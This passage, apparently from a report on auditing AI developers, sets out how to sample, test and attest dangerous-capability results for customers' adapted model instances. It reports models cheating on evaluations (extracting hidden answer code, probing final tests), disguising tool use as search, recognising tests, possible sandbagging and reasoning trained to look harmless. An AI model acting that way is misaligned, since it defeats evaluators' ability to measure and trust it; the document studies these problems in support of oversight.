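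After the release, OpenAI checked its forecasts by measuring the same behaviour in real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. A revised forecast for harassment was about 37 per 100,000, and the measured rate was about 63. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later measured 35.2. It attributes most of its largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service. Such differences would also be a risk when a developer copies customers' instances for an audit.

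OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a million instances each sent the same number of messages, and five of them misbehaved in every message, the misbehavior would only just reach that frequency.

OpenAI found a fairly convincing way to imitate connected tools, which would still help with a test of adapted instances. In an experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees, a second model simulated the tools. That model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. Another model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones, and it picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model lacked those resources, the figure was 11.6%. A developer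 could use the same technique to give a copied instance a realistic mailbox that sends no e-mails.

OpenAI also asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, and the model labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For conventional evaluations the figure was at least 98.9%, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. A model would probably recognise an auditor's 200 hacking tasks just as easily, even inside a faithful copy of a customer's instance.

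OpenAI publicly filed some of its forecasts with a research registry in March 2026, together with the rules for scoring them, and filed a revised set in April before the team looked at the real rates. Anyone can compare the registered forecasts with the published results, but no outsider saw the conversations, so outsiders can't check the results against the data. OpenAI had registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000, when the correct figure was 267.7. The mistake favoured OpenAI's own method, and readers know about it because OpenAI disclosed it.

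Outside evaluators can run a weaker version of the test on public data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. They had OpenAI's models respond to about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real use. For ordinary chat, the public data gave a rough but useful guide. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with tools and long tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. About two-thirds of the conversations were also very short, with no more than two messages from the user. An auditor can therefore learn something from such data about a base model in everyday use, but very little about an instance with years of memories and a connected mailbox.

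### Outside advice on OpenAI's own fine-tuning

The gpt-oss review came closest to letting outsiders shape a test of adapted models. To test malicious fine-tuning, OpenAI trained its own copies of the model further in biology and hacking. It ran these experiments itself because, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), few organisations outside the major AI companies have the necessary computing infrastructure and expertise. METR and other outside groups reviewed the method.

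METR received an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests on o4-mini, which OpenAI had fine-tuned the same way in a trial run. METR could also ask the researchers questions. OpenAI limited the recommendations to those that concerned catastrophic risk and could be carried out within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI then ran the experiments on the larger gpt-oss model.

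OpenAI says it adopted 9 of the 17 recommendations. METR's table lists 8 as adopted and one more as partly addressed, which may explain the difference. OpenAI accepted five of METR's seven suggestions for drawing out the model's full ability, but only two of its six suggestions for additional tests.

The review did lead to improvements. METR asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can spot mistakes in laboratory procedures. This test mattered because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had not beaten the experts. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected one. OpenAI also added training data that more closely resembled the test, as METR had recommended.

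METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for deciding from the results whether a model had "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI first replied that it makes a holistic judgement, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It didn't tell METR what the thresholds were, why it had chosen them or how it had registered them. METR could therefore judge how well OpenAI had run the experiments, but not whether the thresholds were sensible.

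METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR reports that its conclusions did not change, but that OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to differences between the draft and published papers. Contract excerpts that OpenAI has released give it similar approval rights over other assessors' publications and treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. If a developer applied such terms to a test of customers' instances, it could withhold even the totals.

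METR's review would be harder to repeat on customers' instances. The fine-tuned copies belonged to OpenAI, so the company could show transcripts to METR without exposing anyone's data. Reviewers of a test on customers' models would have to judge the method from its description and the final numbers.

SecureBio, an outside organisation, wrote a dangerous-capability test in virology that asks how to fix problems in laboratory experiments. OpenAI ran the test on GPT-5.4 and reported the score, but it tested only the base model. Every model it listed beat the median expert's 22.1%. OpenAI already tests each customer's fine-tuned model automatically before release, so it could probably add such questions without much new engineering. It would have to keep the scores and tell customers that an outsider would receive the totals.

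## Choosing the instances and reading the totals

The developer in the example will test 3,000 adapted instances, but the auditor wants to know about all 1,000,000. How far the auditor can generalise from the sample depends on the sampling frame, the list the developer draws the 3,000 from. The developer controls this list because only its records show which accounts have memories, fine-tuned models or connected tools.

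### Which instances are on the list

The auditor first has to decide what counts as an instance. Suppose a bank fine-tunes one model and gives it to 50,000 employees, each with a separate memory. If the bank's model is a single entry on the list of a million, it has a 0.3% chance of being among the 3,000 sampled. If every employee's copy has its own entry, the sample will include about 150 of them. Counting by model suits a search for dangerous fine-tuning, while counting by employee suits a search for dangerous memories or tools. If 400,000 of the million entries are unused accounts with empty memories, about 1,200 of the 3,000 tests will in effect be tests of the base model.

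Under some contracts, the developer has no complete instance to test. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an option for eligible business customers under which the company keeps neither their prompts nor the model's answers after processing a request. If such a customer stores its assistant's memory on its own servers and sends only the relevant parts with each request, OpenAI never holds a complete instance that it could copy. OpenAI says the organisations it works with handle health data, confidential business plans and proprietary research, material that could give an instance unusual skill.

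Other exclusions are a matter of permission or convenience. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, fine-tuning isn't eligible for Zero Data Retention, and the company keeps the associated data until the customer deletes it. OpenAI could therefore test fine-tuned models if its contracts allowed it. For the tests on past conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI left out business customers, its own employees, and users of Codex, its coding tool. It also left out chats with attached files, but only because its software couldn't yet process them. These gaps would be a problem for an auditor looking for hacking skill, who would particularly want to include people who write code and upload files.

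It may be possible to close some of these gaps. OpenAI is introducing automated checks that look for misuse across a customer's related requests and show its staff only the category and severity of any problem. If the customer agreed, a similar system could run an auditor's test on instances that no employee is allowed to read. Copies hosted by other companies, such as the OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud, need a different solution. Anthropic applies its policies for certain models, including Claude Mythos 5, wherever customers use them, even on third-party clouds. An auditor could likewise define its list by model instead of by host, but it would then need every host to take part.

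The auditor can at least ask the developer to account for the missing instances. In the example, the developer might report that 700,000 instances are on the list, and that it excluded 180,000 because of contracts, 90,000 because users opted out and 30,000 for technical reasons. The auditor could compare the total of 1 million with a figure compiled for another purpose, such as the number of accounts in the developer's billing records. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) requires a similar check in elections. Each county keeps a list of its paper ballots that is independent of the voting machines, and counties that can export the machines' records check that the two totals match.

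### Drawing the sample in public

A developer that chose the 3,000 instances itself could pick safe ones, or draw them at random and redraw until it liked the result. If 1,000 of the million instances were dangerous, about one random sample in 20 would contain none of them. A developer that knew which instances were dangerous would therefore need only about 20 draws to get a sample without any.

Colorado prevents this by fixing the list before anyone knows the random number. By the tenth day after an election, each county uploads its list of ballots with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the list. On the thirteenth day, state officials hold a meeting where members of the public take turns rolling a ten-sided die to produce a number of at least 20 digits. Software then uses this number to select the ballots officials check by hand. In 2025, counties finished counting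 on November 14 and the state held its dice meeting on November 17, according to the Colorado Secretary of State.

An AI developer could follow the same order. It would number its instances, replace customers' names with arbitrary codes and send the auditor a hash of the list. Both would then wait for a random number from a source that neither controls. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs one such source, which publishes a signed, time-stamped random string about once a minute. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* lists among its aims preventing auditors from biasing a selection and preventing the people they audit from knowing it in advance.

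In *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection*, a draft procedure for choosing committee members at an internet standards body, Eastlake (2024) recommends publishing the exact selection formula beforehand. As the source of randomness, he prefers government lottery numbers to share prices, which trading suspensions and mergers can make ambiguous. Nobody may renumber the list once it is frozen, because adding or removing one entry would change who is selected. If the draw picks someone ineligible, the organisers skip that person and take the next one. A developer could abuse this rule by declaring an awkward instance ineligible after the draw picks it, so the auditor should agree the permitted reasons in advance and ask for the number of skips.

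A public draw doesn't reveal instances that the developer left off the list. It also doesn't stop the developer from altering an instance after the draw, since a hash of the list fixes only the codes. Colorado's counties also hash the file that records how the machines read each ballot. A developer could similarly hash the contents of all million instances before the draw, but the hashes would be useful only if it also saved all the instances' memories at that moment. An easier precaution is to freeze the 3,000 selected instances within minutes of the draw, which leaves little time to change them.

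### What zero out of 3,000 means

Suppose the developer tests all 3,000 instances and flags none. If a share p of the instances on the list is dangerous, and the test flags every dangerous instance it is run on, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. When p is 0.1%, that chance is about 5%. Any higher share would produce at least one flag more than 95% of the time. The 95% upper bound on p is therefore about 0.1%, or roughly 1,000 of the 1,000,000 instances.

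Surgeons use the same calculation for complications they haven't yet seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives a shortcut, which is to divide 3 by the number of patients if there are more than 30. The bound is an upper limit rather than an estimate, so the number of dangerous instances could be zero or 900. A single flagged instance would raise the bound to about 1,600. To lower it to 100, the developer would have to test about 30,000 instances without flagging any, which would take 30 million attempts.

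The bound also depends on how reliably the test flags dangerous instances. If it flags them only half the time, the true number could be as high as 2,000.

Exclusions have a larger effect. If the developer left 300,000 instances off the list, the 0.1% bound applies only to the other 700,000, which means up to about 700 dangerous instances among those. The test provides no information about the 300,000. If 1% of them were dangerous, that would add 3,000 dangerous instances, and the developer would still truthfully report finding none in the 3,000 it tested. It would be misreporting if it claimed that fewer than 0.1% of all its instances were dangerous.

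Crashes create a smaller gap of the same kind. If 150 copies fail to run, as in the earlier example, the bound for instances that can run the test rises only from 0.100% to 0.105%. But the auditor still knows nothing about the roughly 5% of the list, or 50,000 instances, that those copies represent.

### Testing more of the unusual instances

A simple random draw gives every instance the same chance, so it mostly selects ordinary ones. Suppose 10,000 of the million instances are heavily adapted, meaning the customer has fine-tuned them or connected many tools. A simple draw of 3,000 would include only about 30. A stratified draw divides the list into groups and takes a set number from each, for example 1,000 heavily adapted instances and 2,000 others. The table shows the 95% upper bound for each group, taken separately, if the developer flags none.

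| Draw | Heavily adapted instances tested | Most that could be dangerous, of 10,000 | Other instances tested | Most that could be dangerous, of 990,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 30 | About 950 | 2,970 | About 1,000 |
| Stratified | 1,000 | About 30 | 2,000 | About 1,500 |

The stratified draw gives much better estimates for the heavily adapted instances and somewhat worse ones for the rest. That is probably a good trade if most ordinary instances behave much like the base model.

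A risk-weighted draw gives each instance its own chance of selection, based on its memory size, tools and further training. OpenAI's researchers suggest a similar approach for failures too rare to appear in an ordinary sample. They would sample more heavily from conversations where misbehaviour is more likely, then correct for the skew.

Without the correction, the estimate can be far too high. Suppose the developer flags 20 of the 1,000 heavily adapted instances it tests and none of the 2,000 others. That is 2% of the heavily adapted sample, and the full group has 10,000 instances, so the better estimate is 200 dangerous instances in the million. Pooling the two samples would give 20 out of 3,000, or about 6,700 in the million.

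A risk-weighted draw can also produce erratic estimates. An instance with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts as 10 instances, while one with a one-in-a-thousand chance counts as 1,000, so flagging just one of the latter raises the estimate by 1,000. The developer could also hide suspect instances by giving them low risk scores. The auditor can make this harder by defining risk with simple counts, such as the number of connected tools, and by drawing part of the sample from the whole list with equal chances.

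### What averages and privacy rules hide

If 2,999 instances solve 20 tasks each and one solves 120, the mean is 20.03. It would be 20 if all 3,000 had solved 20, so an auditor who saw only the mean would not notice the dangerous instance. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) expect the mean and the maximum to be the most informative results in most cases, because the mean describes typical behaviour and the maximum usually reveals the most worrying behaviour. They are discussing repeated runs of one model, but their reasoning applies equally to a population of instances.

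When the sample is large, the maximum can instead overstate what the best instance can do. If all 3,000 instances were equally skilled and solved 45 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 5 due to luck, the best score would probably be around 62, above the 60-task line by chance. The auditor could require in advance that the developer retest every flagged instance on new tasks and report both counts. It should also ask for the upper tail, such as the number of instances that solved 50 to 59 tasks, because a slightly better harness might move those over the line.

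Rules that protect customers can remove these figures. *Clio* (2024) describes a system for studying how people use Anthropic's Claude without revealing private information. The system groups similar conversations and drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. A model then reads the summaries of the remaining groups and removes any that contain private details.

If the developer reports a count only as "fewer than ten", the auditor's best estimate could be anything from zero to 3,000 dangerous instances, because each instance in a simple random sample represents about 333 on the list of a million. Breakdowns make the problem worse, because hiding a small count can require hiding a larger one too. Suppose the developer flags 15 instances, 11 belonging to businesses and 4 to individuals. If it publishes the total and the business figure, anyone can subtract to find the 4. It would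 have to hide the business figure as well, and the auditor would no longer know which kind of customer to worry about.

Adding random noise has a similar drawback. If the noise typically moves a count by about 10, a true count of 400 remains useful, but the auditor can't tell a true count of four from zero. An error of 10 in the sample also becomes an error of more than 3,000 when scaled up to the full list. If the noise typically moved the count by only 1, the auditor could usually tell four from zero, but it would protect customers less.

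A reasonable compromise is to release the exact number of flagged instances without any breakdown, and to apply the minimum group size only to breakdowns by industry or country. An outsider who reads that 4 of 3,000 unnamed instances passed a hacking test learns very little about any customer. The maximum belongs to a single customer, so the developer could report it as a range, such as 100 to 119 tasks. Written descriptions of the flagged instances are riskier. *Clio* notes that formal guarantees such as differential privacy are hard to apply to detailed text, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how private information can be extracted from the output of systems like Clio.

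### How scoring rules move the total

The rule for counting a success can matter more than the choice of instances. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's standard harness, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the final tests would check.

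METR calculated the result in three ways. The last column of the table applies the same methods to an invented instance from the running example. This instance solves 72 of the 200 tasks, 16 of them by cheating. The threshold for flagging is 60 tasks, or 30%.

| Treatment of cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | 95% confidence interval | The invented instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 56 of 200 (28%), not flagged |
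| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 56 of 184 (30.4%), flagged |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range | 72 of 200 (36%), flagged |

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left it with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. It concluded from other evidence, including benchmark scores OpenAI had shared, that the model's software and research skills were not far beyond those of other leading models. METR also thinks that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so a developer could alter the total without changing the scoring rule.

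None of the three treatments of cheating is right for every test. An instance that breaks out of its test environment has demonstrated some of the skill a hacking test is meant to measure, while one that finds a forgotten answer file may have demonstrated very little. The auditor should choose the main treatment before the run and ask for the number of flagged instances under all three. Figures of 2, 5 and 40, for example, would show that the result depended mostly on how cheating was treated.

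Even the answer format can hide a difference between models. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) report in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that OpenAI gave SecureBio's virology test to two of its models, o1 and o3, and both scored 59% when they had to pick a single correct option for each question. SecureBio later tested them with its recommended format, which requires finding every correct option, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The single-answer format may have been too easy to show o3's improvement.

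### What the report has to contain

STREAM is a checklist of 28 criteria, drawn up in consultation with 23 experts. It covers a test's purpose and construction, the effort to draw out the model's ability, the results, comparisons with people, and the interpretation. It assesses how well a developer reports a test, not whether the test was good. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on the circumstances of an audit, such as who carried it out, what access they had and who paid them.

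Neither checklist was made for a sample of customers' instances. STREAM requires developers who use only some of a test's questions to explain how they chose those questions, and it makes sense to require the same of developers who test only some instances. A report on the running example would need at least the following.

| Item | What the developer or auditor should state |
|---|---|
| List of instances | Its date, its size, what counts as an instance, and the number excluded for each reason |
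| Draw | The method, the hash of the list, the source of the random number, and any skipped entries |
| Test | The number of tasks and attempts, and one sample task with dangerous details removed |
| Harness | The tools, time and token limits, which safety filters were on, and how many refusals there were |
| Completion | How many of the 3,000 copies ran, crashed or needed a rerun |
| Results | The mean, the maximum, the number over the line, the number just below it, and the upper bound |
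| Scoring | The main rule, and the number flagged under each treatment of cheating |
| Comparison | The scores of the base model and of human experts on the same tasks |
| Interpretation | Which results would have indicated danger or ruled it out, and whether the auditor decided this beforehand |
| Auditor | Its expertise, access, funding and conflicts of interest |
| Expiry | The date or change after which the result no longer applies |

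Comparing instances with the base model shows whether adaptation made any difference. If the base model already solves 58 tasks, many instances will pass the threshold with only a little help from adaptation, and the auditor should worry about the base model first. Expert scores help readers judge what the results mean in practice. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six biology and chemistry tests and plausibly matched them on the others.

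Developers left much of this out of their published reports in 2025. Reed and colleagues examined reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that were among the most detailed. None included a sample question, fully described how the company had drawn out the model's abilities, or specified what results would have proved its conclusions wrong. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports by developers and outside evaluators from 0 to 2 on each of nine features. The overall average was 0.86, but the average was only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how the auditors were selected and paid.

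When details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and including a statement from that body in the published report. The expiry date is easier to provide. Staufer and colleagues suggest that auditors state what would make their findings obsolete, such as substantial fine-tuning. Customers' instances gain new memories every day, so an auditor might set a date for the next test and a limit on how much an instance can change before the developer must retest it.

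## What the developer signs

An auditor can't observe most of what the developer reports about the 3,000 instances. If the developer says it reran 12 copies and skipped two entries in the draw, the auditor has only the developer's word for it. An attestation is the developer's signed statement that facts like these are true.

Suppose the developer reports that it flagged none of the 3,000, and a year later a former engineer reveals an earlier run that flagged six. If nobody had asked about earlier runs, the company could reply that its figure was accurate and that it never claimed to have run the test only once. If it had signed a statement that it reported every run, that statement would be false, and the company would face whatever consequences the contract or the law attached. The signature also shows who is responsible for the mistake. Without it, the engineers who ran the test, the manager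 who chose which run to send and the lawyer who approved the letter could all blame one another. Before signing, an officer will usually ask the engineers whether the statement is true, which will reveal some errors.

### Facts, knowledge and completeness

How much a signature is worth depends on the wording above it.

| Kind of statement | Example | What would make it false | What it leaves open |
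|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | "Safety filters were off during every attempt." | One attempt with a filter on | Anything it doesn't mention, such as a shorter time limit |
| Knowledge | "We are not aware of any change to the instances after the draw." | Someone at the company knew of a change | Changes that nobody looked for |
| Completeness | "We have reported every run." | One missing run | What counts as a run |

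Developers have honest reasons to limit a statement to what they know. No company can prove that none of its engineers touched any of 3,000 instances, and a careful lawyer won't let an officer sign a statement that implies otherwise. But a statement limited to what the company knows can reward it for not looking, and whose knowledge counts is unclear when a company has thousands of employees. Contracts for the sale of a business often address both problems by naming the people whose knowledge counts and requiring them to make reasonable inquiries first. An auditor could ask for the same.

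An accurate statement can also mislead readers. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold. The auditor should therefore ask the developer to sign the range and its doubts along with the headline figure.

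Leaving out earlier answers can have a similar effect. Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 cited a survey in which none of 16 employees believed that better tools could make the model a substitute for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) reports that three of the 16 had first called this likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after the company followed up with them. METR thinks the follow-up may have pressured them, though it couldn't tell how much. The final count was correct, but a signed statement of completeness would have had to include the original answers.

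### METR's assurance checklists

METR first used what it calls an assurance checklist in its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. Interpreting a test of a model's visible behaviour requires facts that only the developer knows. For example, if training had taught the model to hide a skill, a low score would be weak evidence that the model lacked it. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence that the measured capabilities were not misleading. Readers could not judge the answers because METR left the checklist's specific wording out of the public version. Lucas Sato of METR confirmed the omission in an online comment and said that none of the redactions had affected the conclusions.

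METR used a similar checklist for Anthropic's summer 2025 sabotage risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against their developer's or users' wishes. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reproduces ten assumptions. For each one, METR asked whether Anthropic could confirm it and requested a brief explanation, but it did not publish the answers. The table paraphrases six of the assumptions and suggests how an auditor could adapt them to customers' instances.

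| What METR asked Anthropic to confirm | Kind of statement | A version for adapted instances |
|---|---|---|
| No training had quietly reduced a capability relevant to Anthropic's thresholds for autonomy or AI research | Fact | No filter, update or retraining lowered scores on the auditor's tasks before the run |
| The model had no surprising features unknown to METR, such as online learning or a scratchpad shared by many instances | Completeness | Here is every way in which an instance can store information or pass it to another |
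| There was no known reason for the model's written reasoning to look misleadingly clear or harmless | Knowledge | The same, including for copies that customers trained themselves |
| Nobody had observed the model deliberately underperforming during training, and monitoring should have detected it | Fact, supported by a check | Software searched the transcripts for underperformance, and this is what it found |
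| The model had no known capabilities that required tools or settings METR lacked | Knowledge | Each copy had working versions of all the customer's tools |
| Anthropic knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential for estimating the most the model could do | Completeness, limited to knowledge | The same, after asking the teams that run memory, fine-tuning and connected tools |

The item on deliberate underperformance is stronger than a plain "not observed" because it also requires monitoring that should have caught the behaviour. Without that requirement, a company that had never looked for the behaviour could truthfully confirm the item.

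The item on surprising features is the most relevant to adapted instances. A system with online learning keeps changing as people use it, and a shared scratchpad lets many copies leave notes for one another. A test of one fresh copy would miss the effects of either feature. METR was asking about models at release, where such features would be unusual. In a service built on memory, they are part of the product, so a developer could honestly confirm that its instances had no "surprising" features even if each one held thousands of memories. Requesting a full list of features avoids relying on the developer's judgment of what is surprising.

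### A corrected answer and one interview

Another assumption on the checklist was that training had not directly rewarded or punished what the model wrote in its reasoning. Such training can teach a model to write harmless-looking reasoning without changing what it does, which makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Anthropic first answered that the amount of this pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report. The error in its first answer apparently came from miscommunication inside the company.

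The correction affected METR's analysis. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that concealing a bad motive might not be complex, and that a model could learn to do it without writing the motive down, especially if training had put pressure on its reasoning. METR recorded this as a significant issue but still agreed that the overall risk was low.

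METR found the problem only by asking follow-up questions on five subjects after Anthropic had filled in the checklist. It could not check all of the answers. For example, Anthropic explained how it had estimated the growth in computing power between models, but METR could not verify the figures directly. An auditor should set aside time for questions after the developer has signed a draft.

METR also tried to check the answers with Anthropic's staff. It asked the company to share the completed checklist internally so that employees could see its claims. It also asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, to see whether their accounts matched. Anthropic openly called for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time of publication, METR had done only one interview, in which it noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

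A single interview would rarely uncover a problem that few people knew about. If one in ten of the relevant employees knew that an answer was wrong, and each would say so, interviewing one at random would have a 10% chance of revealing it, and interviewing twenty would have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰). Volunteers aren't a random sample, and people who know something awkward may be less likely to come forward. For a test of customers' instances, the relevant group might be only 15 or 20 engineers, so an auditor could interview all of them.

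### Later questionnaires

OpenAI gave METR a further set of assurances for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model it released in November 2025. This time METR published a summary of them. Some were statements of fact, such as that OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities. Others covered only what OpenAI knew. OpenAI said it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results, and that it had shared any techniques "known to drastically improve performance". That last assurance leaves out techniques that each improve performance moderately but could add up to a large improvement. METR said it had not verified the assurances and had assumed they were true.

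In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that examined each company as a whole, including its internal use of AI, rather than one model before release. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored them. The pilot included a questionnaire, and OpenAI updated its answers to the key claims when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It would be good for developers to update their statements about customers' instances too, because these could become outdated within weeks.

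To assess whether people could learn what an AI agent was doing by monitoring its written reasoning, METR relied partly on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR also considered how the models were built, how well they performed on four benchmarks without written reasoning, and experiments on how misleading the reasoning could be. This other evidence might have revealed whether the companies' statements were wrong.

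METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that any participant could also leave the pilot silently before approving the use of its non-public information. A company that disliked a question could have withdrawn instead of answering it, and the public would not have known. An auditor who relies on attestations needs the right to disclose publicly when a company refuses to sign.

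### What financial auditors do with signed statements

Financial auditors have relied on management's signed statements for decades, under rules that limit how much weight auditors can give them. The main international standard is the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's ISA 580, *Written Representations*. It requires auditors to ask management to confirm in a letter that it has fulfilled its responsibility for preparing the financial statements, given the auditors all the relevant information, and recorded every transaction. The letter's date must be as close as practicable to that of the auditor's report, and not after it.

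Under ISA 580, these letters are necessary evidence but not sufficient on their own. If management confirms in writing that the company has $10 million in the bank, the auditor still asks the bank. If management refuses to give the required confirmations, or the auditor doubts management's integrity enough to consider them unreliable, the auditor must decline to give an opinion on the accounts.

A test of customers' instances has no obvious equivalent of the bank that confirms a company's balances, because the developer holds the instances, the transcripts and the scores. A developer that rents its computers could ask the cloud provider to confirm how much processing the test used, but that would show only that something had run. The auditor has to look for outside evidence piece by piece, and has to rely more on a signed statement than it would in an audit of accounts.

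Auditors also distinguish two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute. To give it, an auditor collects enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then states a positive opinion, for example that the figures are fairly presented. Limited assurance requires less work, mainly questions to management and checks on whether the numbers are plausible. The auditor then states only that they found nothing to suggest that the figures are materially wrong.

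For the 3,000 instances, an auditor could probably support limited assurance by interviewing the engineers, comparing the number of instances with billing records and checking that the base model's score looked normal. Reasonable assurance would also require testing the underlying records or repeating part of the work. A signed statement alone would not be enough for either. Even reasonable assurance would cover only whether the developer had reported the test correctly, not whether the test was good.

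Reviews of AI developers vary just as much in depth, but they don't yet use this vocabulary consistently. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal report. An accountant would probably call that limited assurance at most. Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was starting to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Such access lets evaluators check many answers themselves, but it might not extend to customers' instances, which many employees aren't allowed to read.

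Readers may still see little of the evidence. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers of company accounts don't see the auditor's working papers either, but they know roughly how much work an opinion requires because auditors follow common standards.

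### Model clauses for adapted instances

The following clauses are drafts for the running example. Each includes wording that closes some obvious loopholes but makes the clause longer and harder to sign.

> The list dated [date] contains every adapted instance, as defined in Schedule A, that the developer hosted at that time. Schedule B gives the number of instances left out for each reason, and the number that the developer deleted, suspended or reclassified in the previous 30 days.

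Without the last part, a developer could suspend 500 suspicious accounts the night before it froze the list and restore them after the draw. The word "hosted" still leaves a loophole, because it excludes copies on other companies' clouds. Those companies, such as Microsoft, would have to sign their own statements. The developer may also ask for some tolerance, since no count of a million instances will match the billing records exactly. A 1% tolerance would be 10,000 instances, enough to leave out every heavily adapted instance in the earlier example, so any tolerance should apply separately to each group.

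> Each copy started every attempt with the same weights, memories, instructions, files and tools that the customer's instance had at the time of the draw, except for the replacements in Schedule C. Between [date] and [date], the developer made no temporary change to its service that could affect the scores.

A clause that allowed no replacements would be false from the start, because the developer has to replace live mailboxes with replicas. But a developer could also use Schedule C to hide a weak replica, so it should describe what each replica contains. The sentence on temporary changes covers the case where a developer installs a stricter filter across all million instances on the morning of the test and removes it a week later. The first sentence would still be true, because every copy would match its original. The dates for temporary changes should therefore start well before the test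 and end well after it. A developer could still call the change permanent and reverse it after the closing date, so the auditor might also ask for a list of later reversals.

> The developer has reported every attempt by any model at any of the auditor's tasks, including attempts during rehearsal, failed attempts and those run by contractors. It has given the reason for each rerun.

The clause refers to attempts because "run" is easy to redefine. An engineer could call the first run a rehearsal, discard it and report the second as the only run. Counting attempts also makes the statement easier to check, since the total should be three million plus the listed extras and should roughly match the computing logs. The clause doesn't cover practice on similar tasks that the developer wrote itself. An auditor could extend it to tasks "based on" the test, but the developer runs its own hacking evaluations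 all the time, and the two sides would probably disagree about which of those were based on the test.

> The developer ran the harness with the hash [hash] and the settings in Schedule D. The copies received at least the processing speed and priority that customers' instances normally receive.

A matching hash shows that the code is the same, but not that it ran under the same conditions. Suppose the harness allows ten minutes per attempt. An instance that writes 50 tokens a second can produce 30,000 tokens in that time, but on a server at half the speed it can produce only 15,000. The developer could halve the token budget without changing the code, or do so by accident if it ran the test on spare, overloaded machines. "Normally" is also imprecise, since a service may be much slower at busy times. The auditor could ask for the median number of tokens per attempt and compare it with the median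 from the rehearsal.

> Schedule E lists every departure from these statements, however small, that the developer's staff noticed or its logs recorded, with the number of instances affected.

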